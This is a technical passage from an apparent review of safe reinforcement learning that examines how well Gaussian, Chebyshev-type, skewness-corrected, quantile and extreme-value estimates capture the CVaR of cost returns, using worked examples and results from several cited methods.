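WCSAC was safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Walker2d or Hopper. Its safety on Ant means little, because a return of −683 shows that the robot did not learn to run. OQ-SAC was safe on every robot except Walker2d, where one of five runs narrowly exceeded the limit.

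The difference can't be attributed to the Gaussian formula, because the two methods also weight costs differently. Tetteh and Fleming fixed WCSAC's multiplier at 5 for every robot instead of adjusting it during training, and fixed OQ-SAC's at 20 to 30, depending on the robot. On Hopper, OQ-SAC's multiplier was 30, so a given predicted cost counted six times as much as in WCSAC. With a fixed multiplier, training also doesn't compare predicted cost with a limit, so a Gaussian critic that predicts half the true tail cost has the same effect as halving the multiplier.

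Another of their experiments suggests that a sufficiently strong penalty on the mean was enough for safety on Hopper, without a tail estimate. Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's tail average with a plain mean and kept the multiplier at 30. All three runs were still safe, with a worst tenth averaging 0.5 and a higher return of 1,246. SAC-Lagrangian was also safe on Hopper in a single run when they trained it with a mean-cost limit of 5 instead of 25.

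On the navigation task PointGoal1, none of the settings Tetteh and Fleming evaluated was safe, even with better tail estimates. They tried multipliers based on the last ten training episodes, using either the measured CVaR of cost or the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They also tried a critic with 32 quantiles and methods that predict unsafe states or track the remaining cost budget. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard to penalise danger without also penalising progress.

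All of these agents trained on discounted costs with randomly sampled actions, but Tetteh and Fleming evaluated them on undiscounted costs with each policy's average action. The predicted and measured tails could therefore differ even with a perfect critic.

### A Gaussian for disagreement between critics

The newer *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses the normal distribution for a different purpose. It trains five critics that each predict only the mean future cost, and treats their predictions for a given action as draws from a normal distribution. The standard deviation then measures how much the critics' predictions differ, not how much the cost varies between episodes. If an action leads to a collision with probability 0.1 and all five critics have learned the resulting mean cost, the standard deviation is close to zero even though the action is very risky.

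The penalty comes from the Bachelier formula, an option-pricing formula that gives the expected amount by which a normal variable exceeds a threshold. Hou and colleagues place the threshold c₀ standard deviations above the critics' average prediction. The average then cancels, and the penalty becomes

σ_c × (φ(c₀) − c₀ × Φ(−c₀))

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the critics' predictions. At their default settings, c₀ is 1.795 and the expression in parentheses is 0.0145. The method multiplies the penalty by another 0.15 before adding it to the cost advantage, so each unit of disagreement contributes only 0.0022 units. The disagreement would have to vary about 460 times as much as the cost advantage to have the same influence on the update. At these settings, the penalty can probably change the policy only slightly.

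Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks, using five seeds per method on each task (175 runs in total). No other method had both a higher mean return and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is a weak test, because a method with the highest return on every task would pass even with the worst CVaR. On one task, Push1, BCPPO was at least as good as every other method on both measures.

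The comparison includes WCSAC, with its Gaussian cost model, and a method with a quantile critic, but the two differ in more than how they model cost. WCSAC reuses old data and runs on soft actor-critic, while the quantile method runs on PPO. Hou and colleagues also replaced the tasks' own safety costs with an artificial cost that adds a small amount for large actions and spikes whenever the size of the robot's observation vector exceeds 15. They describe this as a controlled stress test, and the threshold has no common physical meaning across the five tasks.

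They state that the penalty is neither the probability of a tail event nor a guaranteed bound on the critics' error, and that it gives no safety guarantee. It works only while the multiplier on the mean cost is positive. Once that multiplier falls to zero, the agent maximises reward alone, however much the critics disagree and however high the cost of its worst episodes.

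## Detecting the error and correcting it

Anyone who trains an agent with the Gaussian formula can check the formula afterwards by running the final policy for complete episodes and comparing the formula's value with the average cost return of the worst episodes.

### Four numbers from 100 episodes

The check uses the share of episodes with no cost, the coefficient of variation, the skewness, and the ratio of the empirical CVaR to the Gaussian formula. Suppose that of 100 episodes from policy A, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. As before, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. Ten costs are 90 above the mean and ninety are 10 below it, so the average cubed deviation is 0.1 × 90³ − 0.9 × 10³ = 72,000. Dividing by 30³ gives a skewness of about 2.67.

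| Measure at α = 0.1 | Policy A | Normal, nonnegative costs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with zero cost | 90% | 0% |
| Coefficient of variation | 3 | Below about 0.4 |
| Skewness | 2.67 | 0 |
| Empirical CVaR / Gaussian formula | 100/62.65 = 1.60 | 1 |

The ratio shows the size and direction of the error at one tail mass. The other three numbers indicate the shape of the distribution that produces the error, which matters for choosing a remedy. Policy B has the same mean and standard deviation, but it has no zero-cost episodes, a skewness of 9.85, and a ratio of 37.1/62.65 = 0.59.

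The actual CVaR and the Gaussian estimate must be calculated from the same list of costs, with the same discounting, before one is divided by the other. For an agent that incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 at every step, the undiscounted episode cost over 1,000 steps has a CVaR of about 117, while the Gaussian formula gives 13.7 for the discounted cost return. Their ratio is 8.5, even though both the episode cost and the cost return are close to normally distributed. For nonnegative costs, the correct ratio can't exceed 1.60 at α = 0.1 or 1.49 at α = 0.125, so a higher value means that the costs or the discounting don't match.

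The evaluation should also reproduce the randomness that the constraint covers, which for TRC means sampling actions from the policy instead of using its average action. Tetteh and Fleming draw a new layout for every evaluation episode, so their data include the variation between easy and hard layouts. They also compute their statistics separately for each training run and then average them, because pooling episodes from several runs would mix different policies and could create peaks that appear in no single policy's distribution.

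A ratio of 1 doesn't show that TRC's constraint was accurate, because TRC takes its mean and variance from networks and surrogates. Comparing the constraint value logged in training with the Gaussian formula computed from the evaluation episodes reveals errors in those estimates. Biased training of the square network, for example, can lower the formula's value from 13.5 to 12.4 for a cost return that is almost normal.

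### What a finite sample can show

At α = 0.1, a sample of 100 episodes has ten tail values. The number of costly episodes in a sample from policy A varies, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. If only seven occur, the ten worst episodes include three with no cost, and the empirical CVaR is 70. If thirteen occur, it is 100, which is the true value. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true value, and it averages 88.

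The ratio varies less than the empirical CVaR because high-cost episodes raise both its numerator and its denominator. In about 96% of samples from policy A, it lies between 1.16 and 1.60, so the formula's underestimate is detectable in nearly every sample. With 100 episodes and an exponentially distributed cost return, the standard error is about 13% for the empirical CVaR and about 4% for the ratio. For normally distributed cost returns with a coefficient of variation of up to one third, the ratio's standard error is about 2%, so a ratio above 1.05 is unlikely to be noise.

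With few enough episodes or a small enough α, the tail average rests on a single episode. Hou and colleagues evaluated each policy on 20 episodes and reported the CVaR of the worst 5%, which they acknowledge is just the largest observed cost. Of their 175 trained policies, 18 met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR, which means only that at least one of the 20 episodes went over the budget. For an exponential cost return with mean 1, the largest of 20 values averages 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.3, while the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 4.0.

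A sample of episodes can miss rare disasters entirely. The chance that 100 episodes from policy B contain no disaster is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Every episode then costs 6.98, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is exactly 1. Observing no disaster in 100 episodes rules out, with 95% confidence, only disaster rates above about 3%. If a disaster costs 1,000, a 3% rate could raise the CVaR at α = 0.1 by as much as 300. Getting ten tail values at α = 0.01 takes 1,000 episodes. A good ratio at α = 0.1 doesn't show that the formula is accurate at α = 0.01, because it can be nearly exact at 0.1 and still 60% too low at 0.01.

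### A larger multiplier

The simplest correction replaces k(α) with the worst-case multiplier √((1 − α)/α) and leaves the rest of TRC unchanged, so it needs no new network or data. At α = 0.1, the multiplier rises from 1.755 to 3. An implementer can get the same effect without changing the code by entering the smaller α at which the Gaussian multiplier is 3. That value is about 0.0035, because the normal threshold is then 2.69, the density there is 0.0106, and 0.0106/0.0035 ≈ 3. At α = 0.125, the worst-case multiplier is 2.646 and the equivalent setting is about 0.0106. At α = 0.05, the equivalent setting is about 0.00002, so changing the multiplier directly is simpler.

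If the mean and variance are accurate, the true CVaR at the original α then stays below the limit for every cost distribution. Theorem 2 keeps its form because its proof works for any multiplier. However, the part of its error term that comes from the standard deviation grows by 71% at α = 0.1.

A larger multiplier also makes TRC more sensitive to its flawed surrogate for the second moment. With k = 3, the derivative of the constraint with respect to J_C is negative for any coefficient of variation below 3, up from 1.755 with the original multiplier. In that range, the constraint gradient can point the wrong way. Kim and Oh's trained agents had coefficients of roughly 2 to 4, so some would move into this range. An implementer who raises the multiplier should therefore also add the missing term to the surrogate.

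The larger multiplier reduces reward wherever the actual distribution is far from the worst case. For a nearly normal cost return with mean 10 and standard deviation 2.13, it gives a CVaR of 16.4 instead of the true 13.9, so the agent must act as if its limit were 15% lower. If 1% of episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest cost nothing, it gives 30.8, three times the true CVaR of 10.

In that last case, the bound μ/α for nonnegative costs gives exactly 10, which removes the loss. A policy is therefore safe if either μ + 3σ ≤ L or μ ≤ αL, where L is the CVaR limit. A trust-region method can use whichever condition is easier to meet at the current policy.

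How much reward is lost under a stricter constraint depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming progressively tightened tail-based Lagrangian constraints on PointButton1. Return stayed near zero at every setting, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes remained between 200 and 420, against a budget of 25. In a separate test, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27, while the average cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 and then to 177. With sixteen hazards, return fell to 6.8 and that average reached 397. A more accurate or more cautious tail estimate can't help much if the agent has not found safe behaviour that also earns reward.

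### Chebyshev-type bounds in other trust-region methods

Two related trust-region methods use distribution-free bounds of this type, although neither limits CVaR. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (APO; Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies a lower bound to reward. It maximises J − kV, where J and V are the mean and variance of an episode's return. At least a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + k²ψ) of episodes does better than this value, where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO; Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a corresponding upper bound for safety. It keeps the mean plus k times the variance of the highest single-step cost in an episode below a limit.

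Both methods multiply k by the variance, whereas the worst-case multiplier applies to the standard deviation. The number of standard deviations in the safety margin therefore depends on the scale of the costs. With k = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 30, the margin is 90, or three standard deviations, and the bound covers 90% of episodes. With a standard deviation of 3, the margin is 0.9, or 0.3 standard deviations, and the bound covers only 8%. The guarantee disappears if some policy has zero variance, because ψ is then zero.

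APO's theory includes a term for the new policy's effect on later returns, which TRC's surrogate omits. Zhao and colleagues prove that maximising their full bound never lowers J − kV. In the implementation, however, they got better results by setting the size of that term by hand and averaging over states instead of taking the largest value, so the guarantee does not cover the practical algorithm. They recommend a moderate k because a large one discourages exploration and can leave the agent in a local optimum.

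### Adding the skewness

A less drastic correction uses a third moment to adjust the multiplier to the shape of the distribution. The Cornish–Fisher expansion approximates the quantiles of a distribution that is close to normal. If x is a quantile of the standard normal distribution and S is the skewness, the corresponding quantile of the cost return is roughly

μ + σ × (x + (x² − 1) × S/6)

CVaR averages these quantiles over the worst fraction α. The average of x is k(α). The average of x² − 1 follows from the fact that −xφ(x) has the derivative (x² − 1)φ(x), which gives zφ(z)/α = z × k(α), with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). The result is

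CVaR_α ≈ μ + k(α) × (1 + S × z/6) × σ

For an exponential cost return with mean 1, the skewness S is 2, and the corrected multiplier at α = 0.1 is 1.755 × (1 + 2 × 1.282/6) = 2.50. The corrected CVaR estimate is then 3.50, compared with a Gaussian estimate of 2.76 and a true value of 3.30. The correction changes the error from −17% to +6% at α = 0.1, and from −35% to +2% at α = 0.01.

TRC would need an estimate of the third moment. Expanding the cube of C = c + γC′ gives a recursion for T_C(s), the expected cube of the cost return from state s:

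T_C(s) = E[c³ + 3γc² × V_C(s′) + 3γ²c × S_C(s′) + γ³ × T_C(s′)]

A third cost network can learn T_C from this in the same way as the square network learns S_C, with γ³λ as the weight in generalized advantage estimation. Let J_T be the average of T_C over starting states. The skewness is then

S = (J_T − 3 × J_C × J_S + 2 × J_C³)/σ³

For the agent with a 10% chance of cost per step, V_C is 10, S_C is 104.5 and the recursion gives T_C = 33.80/0.0297 = 1,138.1. The numerator is 1,138.1 − 3,135.7 + 2,000 = 2.4, which yields the correct skewness of 0.25. Because the numerator is a small difference between large numbers, overestimating J_C by 0.1% raises the computed skewness to 0.59. For policy A the numerator is 100,000 − 30,000 + 2,000 = 72,000, and a 1% error in the mean has almost no effect. As with the variance, the estimate is least reliable for agents like the first, which need it least.

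A surrogate for J_T has the same defect as the one for J_S. The usual construction adds 1/(1 − γ³) times the reweighted average of the cube advantage, A_T, and leaves out how the new policy changes V_C and S_C. If the agent's cost probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, J_T rises by 358, but the surrogate predicts 114. The missing part is, to first order, the sum over time steps of

3γᵗG_t² × A_C + 3γ²ᵗG_t × A_S

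where G_t is again the discounted cost accumulated before step t. Kim and Oh's theorems cover only the first two moments, so an implementer would have to prove a new bound for the third. The correction also enters the constraint as kz/6 times the average cubed deviation divided by σ², so its gradient is even more sensitive to small standard deviations than the original.

The expansion assumes a nearly normal distribution and fails when the skewness is large. The table compares the two corrections at α = 0.1.

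| Cost return | True CVaR | Gaussian formula | Worst-case multiplier | Mean/α | With skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent costs, probability 0.1 per step | 13.9 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 100 | 13.9 |
| Rare ten-step visits to a hazard | 6.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 33.0 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 100 | 35.0 |
| Policy A | 100 | 62.6 | 100 | 100 | 92.6 |
| Policy B | 37.1 | 62.6 | 100 | 100 | 173 |
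| Cost of 100 in 1% of episodes | 10 | 18.5 | 30.8 | 10 | 55.2 |

In the last two rows, the correction makes the estimate much worse and pushes it above the maximum possible for any distribution. The corrected multiplier exceeds the worst-case multiplier once the skewness is above 3.3 at α = 0.1, or above 7.1 at α = 0.01. An implementation should therefore cap the corrected multiplier at the worst-case one, and also cap the estimate at the mean divided by α.

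Even below these thresholds, the corrected value can be inaccurate for discrete costs. Policy A's corrected value at α = 0.01 is 173, although no episode has a cost above 100. For a Pareto distribution with shape 3 or less, the third moment is infinite, so the correction is undefined. Sampling noise is a smaller concern. With 100 episodes whose costs are normally distributed, the measured skewness typically differs from zero by 0.24, which changes the multiplier at α = 0.1 by about 5%.

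Adding the fourth moment further improves the estimate in the exponential example, from 3.50 to 3.34, but it would require another network and another surrogate, and would introduce an even larger cancellation.

### Learned quantiles

A more thorough correction is to drop the Gaussian assumption and train a critic to predict the quantiles of the cost return. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) does this in SL-SAC, a Lagrangian method. Its cost critic takes a probability level as an extra input and returns the corresponding quantile. SL-SAC estimates the CVaR by drawing random levels from the worst fraction α and averaging the quantiles the critic returns.

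The resulting error in CVaR is provably at most δ/√α, where δ is the critic's root mean square error over all quantiles. This is 3.2δ at α = 0.1 and 10δ at α = 0.01. The bound is nearly tight. For example, if a critic has learned policy A's mean but not its spread, and predicts 10 for every quantile, then δ is 30, the bound is 95 and the actual error is 90. The CVaR estimate no longer depends on an assumed distribution shape, but it is only as good as the critic's estimates for rare episodes, and δ is unknown during training.

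Keswani and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty multiplier using measured episode costs rather than the critic's estimates. They compute the CVaR of the costs in a window of recent episodes and raise the multiplier whenever the CVaR exceeds the limit. This feedback is free of critic errors, but the window contains few tail episodes, and some of them come from older policies. TRC could use the same idea by multiplying its Gaussian value by the ratio measured in recent episodes, but this would assume that the distribution's shape stays the same during the next update.

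SL-SAC had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Those results are weak evidence about tails because the tables report mean episode costs, as Tetteh and Fleming point out. In a side experiment, Keswani and colleagues found that the critic is sensitive to the choice of optimiser. When they trained it with the noisy optimiser they use for their reward critics, the CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent violated its constraint.

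Quantile critics can also underestimate costs as a whole. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, by Li, Kooij and Spaan, counters this by pooling the predicted quantiles of several cost critics and discarding the lowest ones. If two of 25 values are 100 and the rest are 0, discarding five zeros raises the mean from 8 to 10. If the critics have missed the costly outcome, all the values are 0 and discarding some changes nothing. The method's KL limit restricts how far the policy that collects data may depart from the policy being trained, but it does not bound how the cost tail changes in an update. The paper also warns that control over costs during data collection fails when the critics are unreliable.

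Like SDAC's critic, these critics describe only the current policy, and no surrogate like Ĵ_C predicts the quantiles of a candidate policy. Theorem 2 therefore no longer applies if a quantile critic replaces the Gaussian formula.

There is a way to keep a bound of CPO's type, based on the minimisation formula for CVaR. For any fixed threshold η,

CVaR_α ≤ η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α

with equality if η is the value at risk. The expectation is the mean of an ordinary cost signal that starts counting only when the discounted cost so far, G_t, has passed η. At each step it equals max(G_{t+1} − η, 0) − max(G_t − η, 0), and over the episode these amounts add up to the excess. If the agent's state includes G_t and the time step, CPO's surrogate predicts this mean with the correct gradient.

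ASCPO uses the same technique for a different quantity. It stores the highest single-step cost so far in the state and counts only increases in that value, so the increases add up to the episode's maximum. Zhao and colleagues note that writing the maximum as a sum lets them derive bounds with existing tools. A bound for the excess over η would likewise have to cover an undiscounted sum over a finite episode. The main new error would be noise, since only episodes that exceed η contribute, about 10% of them at α = 0.1.

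### Fitting the largest costs

If the tail is long and data are scarce, extreme value theory offers a compromise between a fixed shape and free quantiles. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold t approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which an excess is at most y with probability

1 − (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

The scale s and the shape ξ are fitted to the data. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, ξ = 0 an exponential one, and a negative ξ a tail with an upper limit. If q is the value at risk and lies above t, then for ξ below 1

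CVaR_α = q + (s + ξ(q − t))/(1 − ξ)

This is exact for exponential and Pareto cost returns, and it works even when the variance is infinite.

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) estimates CVaR by fitting the tail using extreme value theory. In simulations that include financial option hedging, it reports that its estimates can outperform those from the raw sample, which perform poorly when tail observations are scarce. But the method computes gradients by changing each policy parameter slightly and measuring the effect, which limits it to policies with few parameters. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) instead fits the tail separately for each state-action pair, as part of a critic.

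*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVO, the method closest to TRC. EVO builds on CPO's trust region. It sets the threshold at the expected cost, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the costs above it, and takes a high quantile of the fitted excess. It then requires the predicted mean cost plus this quantile to stay below the limit, so it constrains a quantile rather than CVaR.

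EVO fits the tail before each update and then predicts only the change in the mean. Within an update, its constraint is the same as CPO's but with a lower limit. Its gradient contains no information about which actions would shorten the tail, whereas TRC's gradient at least includes the variance. The theorem behind Gao and colleagues' "zero violation" claim bounds only the new policy's expected cost, so the claim applies to average cost, not to every episode. A second theorem bounds the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit, but does not reduce it to zero.

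The EVO experiments support the generalized Pareto fit more than the guarantee. The generalized Pareto distribution fitted training costs better than a normal distribution across several tasks, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the fitted and observed distribution functions. In training runs with six seeds per method, EVO's average cost fell below the limit of 25 and stayed there. EVO kept to the limit with as few as 10 samples for the fit on one task, but needed more than 20 on another. The paper concedes that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are only slightly higher than ordinary ones.

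The shape parameter ξ is uncertain when estimated from a small sample. With ten excesses over the threshold and a true ξ of 0, the estimate is typically off by about 0.3. If the cost return is exponential with mean 1, the threshold is at the mean and the scale is unchanged, raising ξ from 0 to 0.3 increases the estimated CVaR at α = 0.01 from 5.6 to 11.7.

EVO enlarges the sample with episodes from older policies, but the printed correction multiplies each old cost by the importance ratio instead of reweighting the episode. This preserves the mean but distorts the tail. Suppose an update halves the probability of a cost of 100, from 20% to 10%. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 100, but the printed correction changes the old costs of 100 to 50 and leaves them at 20% of episodes, so the estimated CVaR is 50.

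The method also fails on policy A. Its ten costly episodes all exceed the mean by 90, and the likelihood of the fit grows without limit as ξ falls below −1. If an implementer rules out values of ξ below −1, the best fit is a uniform distribution of excesses between 0 and 90. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 10 + 45 = 55, below the Gaussian formula's 62.65.

### Which remedy for which shape

The thresholds in the table are for α = 0.1. "Calculation" refers to the worked examples above and in the earlier sections, not to trained agents.

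| What the episodes show | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any zeros, coefficient of variation below 0.4, skewness near 0, ratio within 5% of 1 | Keep the Gaussian formula and check the estimated moments | Calculation: error of about 1% for frequent independent costs |
| One peak, skewness up to about 3, ratio above 1 | Add the skewness, capped at the worst-case multiplier | Calculation: error falls from −17% to +6% for exponential costs and from −29% to about +7% for hazard visits |
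| Mostly zeros, about a tenth of episodes costly, ratio near 1.6 | Worst-case multiplier | Proof for any distribution; exact for policy A |
| Costs in far fewer than a tenth of episodes, coefficient of variation above 3 | Limit the mean to α times the CVaR limit | Proof for nonnegative costs; exact when at most a tenth of episodes have any cost |
| Two clusters, with more than about a quarter of episodes in the costly one, ratio below 1 | Quantile critic, or a mean constraint on the excess over η | Calculation for the Gaussian error; Tetteh and Fleming's quantile method was safe on HalfCheetah, but so was its mean-cost version |
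| Long tail of unequal costs, skewness above 3 | Extreme-value fit with at least 20 large costs | Gao and colleagues' distribution tests and average costs; better CVaR estimates in the 2024 policy-gradient paper, for small policies only |
| No costly episode, although one is possible | More episodes, or tests that start in dangerous states | Calculation: 100 episodes miss a 1% disaster 37% of the time |
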